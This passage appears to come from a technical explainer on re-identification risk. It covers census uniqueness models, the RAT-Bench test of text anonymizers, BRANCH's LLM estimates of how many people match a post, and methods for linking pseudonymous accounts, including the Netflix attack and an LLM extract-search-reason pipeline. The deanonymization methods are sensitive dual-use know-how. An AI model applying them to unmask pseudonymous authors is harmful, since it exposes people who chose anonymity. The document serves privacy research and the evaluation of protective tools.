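| 10–50% | 336 | 75 | 22% |
| 50–90% | 226 | 126 | 56% |
| Over 90% | 78 | 69 | 88% |

The forecasts are somewhat too high but clearly useful. A simpler version that treated the attributes as independent did much worse on its highest forecasts. It gave 92 records a more than 90% chance of being population unique, but only 62% of them were. Multiplying separate shares makes some combinations look rarer than they are, as with the nurse's job in Eastmere.

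### The copula model

Skinner and Holmes used six attributes and a 10% sample. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) presents a model for dozens of attributes and samples of 1% or less.

The model first estimates how common each value is, for each attribute separately. It then estimates one number for how strongly each pair of attributes is related. Fifteen attributes need only 105 such numbers, although their values can combine in far more ways than any sample could cover.

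A Gaussian copula joins these estimates into one distribution. It treats each person as having a hidden score for every attribute. Each score follows a bell curve, and scores for related attributes tend to rise and fall together. The model divides each curve into one slice per value of the attribute, sized by the share of people with that value. If 10% of people are widowed, the slice for "widowed" covers 10% of the area under the curve for marital status. The probability of a combination of values, p, is the chance that a person's scores all fall into the slices for those values.

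From p and the population size n, Rocher and colleagues calculate two probabilities for a person with that combination. The first, ξ, is the chance that nobody else has it:

ξ = (1 − p)^(n−1)

The other, κ, is the chance that a match is correct:

κ = (1 − (1 − p)^n) / (np)

Nobody knows the matching population k exactly, so κ averages 1/k over all the values k could take. *Record level measures of disclosure risk for survey microdata* earlier proposed a measure of this kind, building on Skinner and Holmes's model.

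Rocher and colleagues applied their formulas to William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts whom Sweeney had identified in medical data from his ZIP code, sex and date of birth. They estimated a 58% chance that he was unique (ξ) and a 77% chance that the match was correct. This ξ implies an average of about 0.54 other people sharing his details. Dividing 1 by the average k of 1.54 would underestimate the chance of a correct match, giving only 65%. If the records had also shown that Weld had five children, that chance would have been 99.8%.

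### Accuracy on known populations

To test the model, Rocher and colleagues assembled 210 populations by choosing different sets of attributes from US census records, a leaked database of Turkish citizens and three surveys. The populations ranged from about 7,000 to 9 million people. Because they had every record in each population, they could count how many people were unique.

In one population of 3 million Americans, the combination of date of birth, area, marital status and sex was unique for 78.7% of people. The model estimated 78.2% when given all the records. When given only 1% of the records, its estimates of the share of unique people were off by an average of 4.1 percentage points across the five sources.

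The model also ranked individuals well by their chance of being unique. In pairs of one unique person and one non-unique person, it gave the unique person the higher chance 84 to 97% of the time, depending on the population.

The evidence on calibration is more limited. Among people the model gave more than a 95% chance of being unique, 6.7% on average were not. A calibrated model would be wrong less than 5% of the time in this group, so this one was slightly overconfident. Its Brier score was 39% lower on average than that of a forecast giving everyone the true overall share of unique people, so the individual forecasts are informative. But the Brier score depends on both calibration and the ability to tell people apart, so this result does not establish that people given a 60% chance are unique 60% of the time.

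The paper is best known for its estimate that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique, a figure its abstract applies to Americans in general. The figure comes from the model rather than a count, and few people reveal 15 of these attributes in a post.

### Does being unique lead to a name?

An attacker who has a unique description of someone still needs a way to link it to a name, which is why Sweeney needed the voter list. *IAPP's On re-identification not really unique in the shopping mall* raised this objection to an earlier paper on credit card data, which had found that four transactions made 90% of 1.1 million people unique and had called them re-identifiable.

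The epidemiologist Stephen Evans made a similar point about the 2019 paper in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at data anonymisation and privacy* (2019). He added that almost all of the paper's examples used exact birth dates and postcodes, which UK medical databases do not give to researchers. He thought the implications were much greater for public social media data.

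Rocher and colleagues were answering a different argument, made by some companies and statisticians, that an incomplete data set protects everyone in it because nobody can be sure that a match is right. They give the example of an employer who finds one record in a health insurer's published sample that fits an employee with breast cancer. The insurer replies that the record might belong to another of its many customers. The employer already has a name, and κ is the probability that the record belongs to that employee, so the insurer's reply is weak if κ is 99%.

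So κ is closer to a match confidence than to a risk estimate, which must also include the chance that the attacker finds a named person who fits. For example, Sweeney's matches for the genome volunteers were almost always right, but she correctly named only about 40% of those who had given all three facts. Census records contain no information about an attacker's chance of finding a match for a post.

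### How identification scales with the number of candidates

Researchers usually test identification methods on a few hundred or a few thousand people, but a post's author could be one of millions. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, forecast how the average success rate falls as the number of candidates grows.

If a method identifies 99% of people in a pool of 100 and 80% in a pool of 1,000, the model predicts that it will identify about 21% in a pool of 10,000. The results would be similar if each person had one of about 2,150 equally common descriptions. Most people in a pool of 1,000 would then have a description to themselves, but in a pool of 10,000 each description would fit four or five people, so a guess would be right about a fifth of the time.

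Some descriptions are more common than others, so the model has two parameters. One is entropy, the average number of bits of information the attacker has about a person. The other is tail complexity, which measures how far the distribution stretches into rare descriptions. If many people have very rare descriptions, they stay identifiable as the pool grows, so the attacker's success rate falls slowly.

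This is another reason adding up bits can mislead. Distinguishing everyone on Earth takes about 33 bits in principle. The model predicts that an attacker with an average of 40 bits per person could identify 99% of the world's population if the distribution has a short tail, but only 45% if it has a heavy one. In the heavy-tailed case, people with very rare descriptions account for much of the average, while others still share their descriptions with someone else.

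Rocher and colleagues checked the model against 476 curves of success rate against pool size. When they forecast the rate for a pool ten times larger than the one measured, the typical error was 5.1 percentage points for exact matching on attributes such as age and sex, and 10.2 points for methods that work from noisy data such as faces, movements or writing.

One of the curves came from a deep-learning method that had identified authors by their writing style among up to 500 candidates. The model predicts that the method's success rate will fall quickly once there are more than 100 to 1,000 candidates. This forecast applies only to that method. A language model can also use the facts in a text, which narrow the pool of candidates differently than style does.

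The scaling law also predicts only an average, so an author can't tell her own risk from it. A 5% success rate could mean that everyone faces a 5% risk, or that one person in twenty is certain to be identified.

### RAT-Bench: from records to texts

RAT-Bench, the test of anonymization tools introduced earlier, applies the 2019 model to text. Krčo and colleagues constructed each test as follows:

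1. They chose five of nine attributes at random and selected a record from US census microdata. The nine were state, sex, date of birth, race, marital status, education, employment status, occupation and citizenship. They kept only records for which κ was above 90%.
2. They added one invented direct identifier: a name, social security number, credit card number, phone number, address or email address.
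3. GPT-4.1 wrote a medical consultation, a chatbot conversation or a meeting transcript that revealed these facts.
4. An anonymization tool cleaned the text.
5. GPT-4.1, set up as the attribute-inference attacker from the Reddit study, guessed the facts from what was left.
6. Krčo and colleagues calculated the risk from the correct guesses.

A recovered direct identifier sets the risk to 1 because it normally belongs to one person, no matter how many people share that person's age or job. Otherwise, the risk is κ, calculated for the whole US population.

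A text counts as re-identified if its risk is above 0.2, which means that fewer than five people match it, including the author. With four matches, a random guess is right 25% of the time. Krčo and colleagues chose this limit because several regulators recommend groups of at least five. The Eastmere nurse, with k = 5 and a risk of exactly 0.2, would not count as re-identified.

Developers more often score these tools by the share of identifiers they remove, but that share doesn't measure the re-identification risk that remains. The table illustrates this with an invented state of a million residents, where ages are spread evenly over 80 years, half the residents are women, one in 50 is a nurse, and age, sex and occupation are independent. It gives κ for a female nurse whose text originally contained her sex, occupation and full date of birth.

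| What the tool removes | Expected number of people who fit | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.34 | 85% |
| Her sex | 0.68 | 72% |
| The day and month of her birth | 125 | 0.8% |

Removing her sex hides one fact completely but barely lowers the risk, while removing just the day and month makes her hard to find even though all three facts stay partly visible.

### Results by tool and difficulty

Krčo and colleagues used 100 profiles and three levels of difficulty. In easy texts, the facts appear in standard form. In hard texts, they are still explicit but written unusually, such as a phone number in words or a name spelled out letter by letter. Implicit texts contain no direct identifiers, and the reader has to infer the facts from context. The table gives the share of texts that still counted as re-identified after cleaning.

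| Tool | Easy | Hard | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anonymization | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Scrubadub | 37% | 89% | 29% |
| GliNER | 67% | 71% | 28% |
| UniNER | 41% | 81% | 37% |
| Textwash | 39% | 55% | 32% |
| TEM | 91% | 85% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1, Anthropic prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic prompt | 48% | 64% | 33% |
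| Llama 3.1 8B, Anthropic prompt | 37% | 72% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1, Rescriber prompt | 45% | 76% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Rescriber prompt | 36% | 63% | 25% |
| Average of the 12 tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

The first six tools look for names, dates and other recognisable items. TEM replaces words at random with similar ones, and the last five are language models instructed to find or remove personal details.

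The average rose from 44% to 69% when the identifiers were in non-standard form. In easy texts, the tools usually removed the direct identifier, and most of the remaining risk came from combinations of indirect identifiers. In hard texts, the tools also missed many direct identifiers. Scrubadub's rate rose from 37% to 89%.

Azure left the least risk in explicit texts, partly because it deleted a lot of harmless material, including words such as "patient". GPT-4.1 with the Anthropic prompt preserved more of the text and did nearly as well on easy texts, but not on hard ones.

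Small differences between tools mean little, because with 100 texts a rate near 30% has a standard error of almost five percentage points. For example, UniNER's rate on implicit texts is 37%, higher than the 32% for unmodified texts, even though masking words should not make a person easier to identify.

A tool can also do well because it has been told what the test will score. Krčo and colleagues separately tested a system in which one model repeatedly attacks the text and another rewrites it. When they gave it the full list of 15 identifiers in the benchmark, only 2% of easy texts counted as re-identified. With a random five of the 15, the rate was 44%, and with Presidio's general-purpose list it was 56%. A tool that estimates risk from a fixed list of attributes would have the same weakness.

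The 32% for untouched implicit texts is surprisingly low, given that every profile was chosen to be nearly unique. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, often failed to infer enough of the facts, and stronger models would probably infer more. But a newer model would not necessarily do better in a test like this, since Krčo and colleagues found that GPT-5 often refused to guess people's attributes. Counting those refusals as failed attacks would understate the risk from models that do answer.

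### What carries over to real posts

RAT-Bench's percentages don't measure an ordinary author's chance of being named, because Krčo and colleagues deliberately chose people with rare combinations of attributes and told GPT-4.1 to reveal every selected fact. Date of birth was one of the nine attributes, so it appeared in roughly five of every nine texts, probably far more often than in real posts. GPT-4.1 both wrote the texts and attacked them, which may have made the hints easier for it to interpret.

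The scoring assumes an attacker who knows which guesses are correct. If the attacker infers five facts and gets one wrong, the benchmark discards the wrong guess and calculates κ from the other four. A real attacker would search with all five and would probably find nobody or the wrong person, so the benchmark overstates the risk in this respect.

Real posts also introduce errors, because people round their ages, change details to protect themselves or describe their jobs loosely. Skinner and Elliot extended their estimator to cover mismatches between two sources, but the extended version requires the probability of each kind of error. Census offices can try out plausible values for these probabilities, but nobody has good figures for how often people alter each kind of fact in pseudonymous posts.

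In another respect the benchmark understates the risk, because it leaves out details that aren't on its list. In one sample conversation, a teenager applying for a science programme mentions living in Springfield, Missouri, names a middle school there and talks about entering a science competition. The risk calculation can use the state, date of birth and level of education, but not the city, the competition or the school, which is probably where anyone trying to find the teenager would start.

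The missing details are a problem for any method that relies on census records. Calculating κ requires the probability of the whole combination, and microdata provide it only for facts that the survey recorded about the same people. For the Eastmere nurse, a survey can supply her age, sex and occupation, but not her accident on the seafront or her relationship with her parents. It may not even identify her town. The smallest areas that researchers could distinguish in the sample of individual records from the 1991 British census had about 120,000 people, and Eastmere has 48,000.

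Other sources can fill some of the gaps. A health survey might give the share of adults with diabetes, and a transport survey the share who cycle. But multiplying those shares by a census count assumes the facts are independent. That assumption made Skinner and Holmes's simpler forecasts too high, even with six ordinary census attributes.

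## BRANCH: asking a model how many people match a post

Language models have learned from health reports, housing statistics, university web pages and many other sources, so they can guess how common almost any detail in a post is, including details that census records leave out. BRANCH combines these guesses into an estimate of k, the number of people who match the post. Zheng and colleagues presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, and it is the most direct attempt so far to have a model estimate this number.

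BRANCH splits the task of estimating how many people match a post into small steps, each with its own prompt, and leaves the arithmetic to an ordinary program. A model can also make the estimate in one go, usually through chain-of-thought prompting, in which it writes out its reasoning and ends with a number.

### From a post to a number

Take a post from Norhaven, an invented city of 800,000 people:

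> I'm 26, autistic, and renting a flat in Norhaven. My social anxiety is bad enough that I listen at the door until the stairs are clear before I take the bins out. I miss having a dog.

The model first selects the facts that someone could plausibly count. The city, the author's age, renting, autism and social anxiety all qualify. Missing a dog doesn't, because no survey counts the people who feel that way. BRANCH treats each selected fact as a random variable, and the aim is to estimate the probability that one person has all five. The chain rule of probability allows this to happen one fact at a time:

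P(A, B, C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B)

Here P(B | A) means the share of people with A who also have B. The facts can go in any order and give the same product if all the factors are right, but some orders need statistics that are much easier to find. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, the share of tech workers who are women is published more often than the share of women who work in tech, so the job should come before the sex. BRANCH's instructions put places first, broad facts before specific ones, and causes before effects, so autism comes before social anxiety.

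Next, the model selects which of the earlier facts each new fact depends on. Keeping all of them would be correct in theory, but the last factor would be the share of autistic 26-year-old renters in Norhaven who have social anxiety, which nobody has measured. So the model drops the earlier facts that would hardly change the estimate. The result is a Bayesian network, a map of which facts depend on which.

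The model then turns each probability into a query like those people type into a search engine. The first query is for a number of people, here the population of Norhaven, and the others are for percentages. Some queries split into sub-queries. Statistics offices usually report ages in bands, so BRANCH queries the share of residents aged 25 to 29 and divides it by five.

The model answers each query from memory and rates its confidence from 0 to 1. In the version that uses o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025, the model tries a simpler query once if its confidence is below 0.55. For example, if o3-mini gives a confidence of 0.4 for the share of 26-year-olds in Norhaven who are autistic, it might then estimate the share of young adults nationwide who are autistic.

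| Fact | Final query | Answer | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in Norhaven | Population of Norhaven | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Is 26 | Share of residents aged 25 to 29, divided by 5 | 8% ÷ 5 = 1.6% | 12,800 |
| Rents | Share of 26-year-olds in Norhaven who rent | 50% | 6,400 |
| Is autistic | Share of young adults in the country who are autistic | 2% | 128 |
| Has social anxiety | Share of autistic people who have social anxiety | 50% | 64 |

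A short program multiplies the answers, which gives k = 64.

The last answer comes from a case in the paper, and the others are made up. In that case, o3-mini with chain-of-thought read a post by someone on the autism spectrum and used 10% for social anxiety, roughly the rate in the general population. Zheng and colleagues put the rate among autistic people at 50%. In Norhaven, missing this dependency between autism and social anxiety would give k = 13 instead of 64, which is five times too small, or an error of log2(5) = 2.32 bits.

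Treating autism and social anxiety as independent exaggerates the risk, because they often occur together. The same mistake understates the risk when two facts seldom occur together. For example, hip injuries are much rarer at 24 than in old age, so using their overall prevalence for a 24-year-old would make k too large.

### How annotators built the reference values

To test BRANCH, Zheng and colleagues collected 220 texts: 130 real Reddit posts, 50 synthetic posts in the same style, and 40 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. They replaced names and other direct identifiers in the real texts with invented ones. The average text has 139 words and discloses about four facts.

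Two annotators did by hand what BRANCH does with a model. They listed the facts, put them in order, decided which depended on which, looked up the shares online and multiplied them. They did this at least twice for each text, with different orders or dependencies, because more than one reading can be reasonable. Two rounds took about an hour, plus half an hour of review. The values of k run from 1 to 56,240,520. The test set has 230 reference values for 106 texts (66 Reddit posts and all 40 conversations).

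Nobody knows the true number of people who match a Reddit post, so the researchers tested the procedure on 100 groups, such as government workers in a particular city, whose sizes were known from census tables and university records. The annotators estimated each group's size from other sources, combining 4.3 facts on average. Their average error was 22.24%, while the census's own margins of error for these groups averaged 24.79%.

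This check is easier than the real task because it uses details that officials count, such as government employment, while posts also mention things like knee injuries and bad landlords. Both annotators worked on about a tenth of the posts, and their values of k for those posts differed by 1.57 bits on average, or a factor of three. An error of 22% is about 0.3 bits, so the disagreement between annotators is a better guide to the accuracy of the reference values for posts.

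Even that may be too optimistic, because two annotators can make the same mistake. And if the annotators and the model both leave out a telling detail because no statistics exist for it, such as the Norhaven author's habit of listening at the door, the test will give the model a perfect score for a k that is too high.

### How close the estimates came

The log error of an estimate k̂ is |log2(k̂) − log2(k*)|, where k* is the reference value. The other main measure is the share of estimates in range, meaning within a factor of five of k*. The researchers chose this factor after an annotator judged that, for a true k of 500, anything from 100 to 2,500 was reasonable.

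That is a generous range. An estimate that made only the social anxiety mistake would be at the very edge of it. Counting as accurate also tells us less when the group is small. If the true k is 5, any estimate from 1 to 25 counts as accurate, but a stranger who had all the names and guessed once would be certain to be right if k were 1 and would have a 4% chance if k were 25.

| Method | Model | In range | Log error | Same error as a factor | Rank correlation |
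|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRANCH | o3-mini | 72.61% | 1.99 | 4.0 | 0.87 |
| BRANCH | GPT-4o | 66.96% | 2.16 | 4.5 | 0.84 |
| BRANCH | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 56.52% | 3.09 | 8.5 | 0.71 |
| BRANCH | Llama 3.1 70B | 51.74% | 3.47 | 11.1 | 0.70 |
| Chain-of-thought | o3-mini | 59.13% | 2.81 | 7.0 | 0.74 |
| Chain-of-thought | DeepSeek R1 | 56.96% | 2.98 | 7.9 | 0.72 |
| Chain-of-thought | o1-preview | 55.66% | 3.06 | 8.3 | 0.76 |
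| Chain-of-thought | GPT-4o | 55.22% | 3.09 | 8.5 | 0.75 |
| Chain-of-thought | Llama 3.1 70B | 46.09% | 3.88 | 14.7 | 0.59 |
| Second annotator | A tenth of the posts | 78.79% | 1.57 | 3.0 | 0.92 |

With o3-mini, BRANCH cut the typical error from a factor of seven to a factor of four. Its advantage was smaller under the stricter limit of a factor of two, which 40% of its estimates met, compared with 34% without it. Annotators agreed with each other within that limit only 51% of the time.

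The rank correlations look better than the errors partly because the texts vary so much in how many people they fit. Telling a post that fits three people from one that fits three million is easy, and having many such pairs in a test raises the correlation.

With 106 texts, the 72.61% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so small differences in the table could be due to chance, but BRANCH's advantage over chain-of-thought with o3-mini is statistically significant. Disagreement among the annotators also limits what the test can detect. The reference values contain errors, so even a perfect estimator would miss some of them.

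The fine-tuned Llama model did about as well as GPT-4o with chain-of-thought but is small enough to run on a good home computer. That could matter because sending a sensitive draft to a company's server for a risk estimate already discloses it to the company.

Zheng and colleagues also tested how much the dependencies contribute. GPT-4o went through BRANCH's steps once treating every fact as independent and once keeping every dependency. The table gives the share of estimates in range.

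| GPT-4o method | Reddit posts | ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 57% | 52% |
| BRANCH, all facts independent | 48% | 67% |
| BRANCH, all dependencies kept | 66% | 57% |
| BRANCH, model chooses | 67% | 67% |

On Reddit posts, using the steps but ignoring all dependencies did worse than plain chain-of-thought. On the conversations, it did as well as letting the model choose the dependencies, perhaps because many conversations contain a name or another direct identifier that is enough to determine k. The main benefit of letting the model choose is good performance on both kinds of text.

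### Errors that hide risk

An author who is told that a post fits 5,000 people when it fits 50 may publish something she would otherwise have changed. With o3-mini, chain-of-thought overstated k, the number of matching people, by more than a factor of five in 24.35% of comparisons, and BRANCH did so in 12.17%. One of the worst chain-of-thought estimates was 2.5 million for a text with a reference value of 1.

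BRANCH's errors of this kind are rarer but still large. They average 4.88 bits, so the estimate is typically about 30 times too high. About 31% of them involve texts with a reference value below 10, meaning that fewer than ten people match. Zheng and colleagues multiply this percentage by the overall rate of such errors and conclude that BRANCH makes a serious error of this kind in less than 4% of all comparisons. Most people who write risky posts would want to know how often BRANCH misses a risky post. That rate must be higher, because only some of the texts match so few people.

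BRANCH's advantage over chain-of-thought grows with the number of facts in a text. For texts with fewer than four facts, 67% of BRANCH's estimates were in range, compared with 61% for chain-of-thought, averaged over o3-mini and GPT-4o. For texts with four or more, o3-mini reached 74% with BRANCH and 55% with chain-of-thought.

BRANCH does better on texts with more facts, possibly because such texts often fit only one or a few people. An estimate cannot go below 1, so a method that tends to give very small numbers will often be right about these texts.

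The two methods also fail in different ways. Of the chain-of-thought errors, 26% came from missed dependencies, 21% from not breaking a hard estimate into parts, and 15% from direct identifiers. In one text, the author named a unique business, so k was 1, but the model assumed that one person in 10,000 used the name and estimated k as 250.

With o3-mini, 46% of BRANCH's errors arose because a query was too specific to answer well. Another 33% arose because the model got a share wrong, such as the share of people who manage social media for a financial coach. In the other 21%, the model had selected too few facts.

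### Does agreement between runs mean calibration?

Models give different answers when they repeat a task, and the size of the differences might indicate how far to trust the answers. Zheng and colleagues ran BRANCH with GPT-4o five times on each Reddit post in the test set and averaged the five estimates. They measured the spread with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the average.

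The average was in range in 68 of 79 comparisons (86.08%) when the spread was below its mean for all posts, and in 35 of 72 (48.61%) when it was above. The spread also flagged five sixths of the serious underestimates of risk for texts that fit fewer than ten people. A tool could use it to warn people about doubtful estimates.

This pattern is the basis for the paper's claim that language models are well-calibrated for the task. But GPT-4o gave no probabilities here that could be compared with the results. Suppose two tools each run BRANCH five times. Whenever the runs agree, one outputs a 99% probability that the estimate is within a factor of five of the true number, and the other outputs 86%. Both use the same evidence about spread, but only the second is calibrated, because its probability matches how often such estimates are that close.

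The 86% could support such a statement, but someone would first have to check it on new posts, because the cutoff between low and high spread came from the same posts as the result. It would also be a probability that k is roughly right, which is different from the probability that an attacker names the author.

The paper comes closest to testing calibration in an appendix, where it turns the five runs into an interval of two standard deviations on either side of their average, with a lower limit of 1. For a quantity that follows a bell curve, such an interval should contain the true value about 95% of the time. The intervals covered about 75% of the values between the annotators' lowest and highest k for each post, but only because they were very wide, typically containing about 2,000 whole numbers.

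The coefficient of variation averaged 1.01, and at that value the lower end of the interval is always 1. For example, an average of 200 with a standard deviation of 200 gives an interval from 1 to 600. An author who sees this interval learns that she might be unique or one of hundreds.

Repeating only the last step, in which the model answers the queries, gave much narrower intervals, each containing about 14 whole numbers. These intervals covered only 46% of the annotators' values. The runs all use the same facts, order and dependencies, so their results are similar even when those choices are wrong.

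Averaging k across runs also understates the risk, as any average of uncertain values of k does. One very high estimate can outweigh four low ones.

### What models know about populations

BRANCH depends on the model's knowledge of statistics, which Zheng and colleagues report is good. On queries about a single attribute, such as the share of a town's residents who work in tech, o3-mini's average error was 16.60% and GPT-4o's was 17.45%. If four shares were all 17% too high, their product would be less than twice the correct value. The typical error in k was a factor of four, so most of it must come from other sources, such as the choice of facts or the harder queries about people who already have several attributes.

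Two benchmarks from late 2025 suggest that models know much less about such subgroups. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović et al., 2025) tests models on 169 tasks built from ten sources of US data on health, income, drug use, crime and other subjects. A typical task is to estimate the probability that a person of a given age has used marijuana. Harder tasks describe the person with two to five attributes. A model scores 100 if its answers are statistically indistinguishable from the survey data, and 0 if they are no better than an uninformed guess.

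When asked for a probability, the best models with public weights averaged 41 on the simpler tasks and 33 on the harder ones. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better on a selection of the harder tasks, but still poorly. A forecaster that gave the true overall rate for every subgroup would score 46 on that selection. Plečko and colleagues note that if the scale were reset so that this forecaster scored zero, every model would score close to zero.

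That result is worrying for BRANCH because its advantage on Reddit posts comes from asking about subgroups, such as how common social anxiety is among autistic people rather than among everyone. If a model's estimates for subgroups are often less accurate than the overall rate, asking for them will sometimes add error.

The benchmark also measures errors in percentage points, so large relative errors on rare traits count as small. A model that answers 2% when the true figure is 0.5% is off by only 1.5 points, but its estimate of k would be four times too large.

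Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) tested both accuracy and calibration in *OpenEstimate*. They computed 178 statistics from data on health, salaries and company finance. Most of the statistics describe people or firms that meet one to three randomly chosen conditions. One example is the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Such figures are unlikely to appear in print, so a model has to infer them. Each model gave a probability distribution for the true value instead of a single number.

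The researchers compared the models' estimates with estimates from small random samples of the same data. Most models had average errors at least as large as those from a sample of five. Estimates from o4-mini were more accurate than those from a sample of five 74% of the time for health and 37% of the time for salaries. Against a sample of 30, those rates fell to 38% and 9%.

Five people is a very small sample for estimating how common a rare trait is. If 10% of a group has the trait, a random sample of five will include nobody with it 59% of the time. But many of the statistics in OpenEstimate are averages, such as weight or cholesterol, so the comparison does not apply exactly to the shares that BRANCH needs.

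The calibration results are more directly relevant. If a forecaster is calibrated, the true value falls in the lowest quarter of its distribution a quarter of the time. For every type of model, it fell there more often, so the models tended to overestimate. In the finance data, even the best models needed three standard deviations on either side of their average to capture 80% of the true values, whereas a calibrated bell curve would need 1.3.

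Renda and colleagues also checked whether models were more accurate when they expressed less uncertainty. The pattern held fairly well for health, but not reliably for salaries or finance. Stated uncertainty differs from the spread between runs, but the result gives reason to doubt that the spread works equally well for every kind of fact.

Looking up the statistics has so far helped little. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4o search results for BRANCH's queries and also tried several commercial search systems. The best of these setups had 67.39% of estimates in range, compared with 66.96% for GPT-4o without search. For 71% of the queries, the first ten results contained no relevant evidence.

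Some of the results were also misleading. One page gave the share of women who had experienced domestic violence in the past year, 1.3%, and the system used it as the share who had ever experienced it, which is between 25% and 30%. Similarly, when Plečko and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 web access for 11 tasks on which it had scored zero, it scored zero on all of them again.

### Newer models and unlabelled posts

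The models that Zheng and colleagues tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and models in use in late 2026 are far more capable. The newer models may well recall more statistics and reason better about dependencies, but nobody seems to have published a rerun of the test on them. One obstacle is that the researchers share the real posts only on request. The public data consists of the 50 synthetic posts, which were for training.

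Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026) came closest to rerunning BRANCH. In *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, they built a simplified version with GPT-5-mini to protect chatbot users. In their system, a small model on the user's computer rewrites a question before it goes to a stronger model elsewhere, and the estimate of k serves as a score for the rewritten text.

BRANCH checks that texts with more direct identifiers receive lower estimates of k, and reports a rank correlation of −0.40. As the paper points out, this relationship holds almost by construction, and the estimates are not calibrated against real population statistics.

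Li and colleagues' design also shows how a tool can misleadingly report an unknown risk as a very low one. When GPT-5-mini had too little information for an estimate, the program used a default population of 400 million, roughly the number of English speakers. The rewritten questions usually scored about 95 out of 100, which corresponds to about 150 million matching people on their scale. Li and colleagues suspect that the default may partly explain why the scores changed so little between versions.

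In Zheng and colleagues' test, the models also received the annotators' list of the facts disclosed in each text, which a real tool would lack. Without the list, GPT-4o's share of estimates in range fell from 55% to about 50% with chain-of-thought.

Li and colleagues measured how well newer models find the facts by themselves. On the synthetic posts, GPT-5-mini found 79% of the facts the annotators marked, and about two thirds of what it reported was correct. Better prompts raised its F1 score, which combines these two measures, only from 70.7 to 72.5.

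Missing a fact can distort an estimate more than using a wrong statistic. If a model overlooked the autism in the Norhaven post, it would apply the general 10% rate of social anxiety to all 6,400 renters aged 26 and estimate 640 matches instead of 64.

### What people do with the number

People who see BRANCH's k need to understand that it describes the risk from someone who already knows the facts in the text. The comic-strip study introduced earlier gives some idea of how they might respond. Krsek and colleagues drew five versions of the tool, each showing either k itself; a meter; a rating of low, moderate or high; the risk from different kinds of attacker; or the effect of each disclosed fact.

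In 98 of the 132 written responses, the character saw the risk differently after using the tool, and 63 of those 98 also described anxiety or distress. The most common reaction, in 87 responses, was to edit the post but keep its main point.

The differences in how people ranked the versions were not statistically significant. The version that showed the effect of each fact came first for 46% of the people who saw it, while plain k came first for only 12% and last for 41%. People also wondered what the estimate left out, such as their earlier posts. BRANCH does leave those out, because it analyses one text at a time.

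All of this comes from stories that participants wrote about invented characters. In 79 of the stories, the character avoided being identified, but this doesn't show whether the tool would protect anyone. The study also didn't test how people respond to errors in the estimate. With BRANCH's typical error, when the tool displays a k of 20, the true number could easily be 5 or 80.

In 16 responses, the character kept rewriting the post to get the best possible score. This is risky when the estimator is imprecise. Suppose an author tries five wordings that each fit 20 people, and the tool estimates 6, 11, 20, 45 and 90. She will probably publish the version marked 90, though it is no safer than the others.

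## Linking pseudonymous accounts and scoring the match

BRANCH estimates how many people fit a post without looking for any of them. An attacker can instead compare a pseudonymous account with thousands of others and pick the most similar one. Some account will always be the most similar, so the attacker also has to judge whether it belongs to the same person.

### The Netflix attack

In October 2006, Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It removed names but kept the date of each rating. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) asked how much a stranger would need to know about a subscriber's viewing to find that person's record.

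Their method scores every record by how well it fits the films the stranger knows about. Similar ratings and dates raise the score, and films with fewer ratings count for more. Each film's weight is 1/log(n), where n is the number of subscribers who rated it, so a film rated by 100 people counts 2.5 times as much as one rated by 100,000.

The method picks the top-scoring record only if it is clearly ahead of the second best. It divides the gap between their scores by the standard deviation of all the scores, and abstains if the result is below 1.5. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.4. If the top two records score 3.1 and 2.2, the gap is 2.25 standard deviations and the method picks the top record. If they score 3.1 and 2.7, the gap is only one standard deviation and the method abstains, even though the best score is the same.

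Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of records, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. Two ratings were enough for 68% of records if the dates were accurate to within three days. For the other 32%, about 3 bits of uncertainty remained, equivalent to eight equally likely records, compared with 19 bits with no knowledge of the subscriber.

Netflix had published the records of only about an eighth of its subscribers, so the person an attacker was looking for would often be missing from the data. Narayanan and Shmatikov therefore ran each search twice, once on the full data and once with the target's record deleted. Their method usually found the record when it was present and reported no match when it had been deleted.

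They also tried the method on real people, on a much smaller scale, by comparing the public ratings of a few dozen users of the film website IMDb with the Netflix records. They found two strong matches, 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the runner-up. For nearly all the other users, the gap was 2 or less. Nobody confirmed the two matches, so the size of the gap is the only evidence that they were right.

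Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave AI agents a similar task with pools of 1,000 subscribers. Given two imprecise ratings and dates, GPT-5 picked the right record 79% of the time and Claude 4.5 picked it 53% of the time. The classical method was right 56% or 60% of the time, depending on how large a date error it tolerated. With eight ratings, both models and the classical method were right at least 97% of the time. The right record was always in the pool, so these results do not show whether the agents would have abstained when it was missing.

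### From film ratings to raw text

The Netflix attack needs structured data, such as ratings of the same films in both places. Lermen and colleagues extended the idea to ordinary posts, in four stages:

- **Extract:** A language model summarises what each account's posts reveal about the author, such as a city, a job or a hobby.
- **Search:** A program turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then finds the accounts whose embeddings are closest to the target's.
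- **Reason:** A language model compares the target with this shortlist and picks the most likely match.
- **Calibrate:** Each proposed match gets a confidence score, and the attacker acts only on matches that score above a threshold.

Testing this requires pairs of accounts that are known to belong to the same person, and people who want to stay anonymous don't announce such links. The researchers found three ways around the problem:

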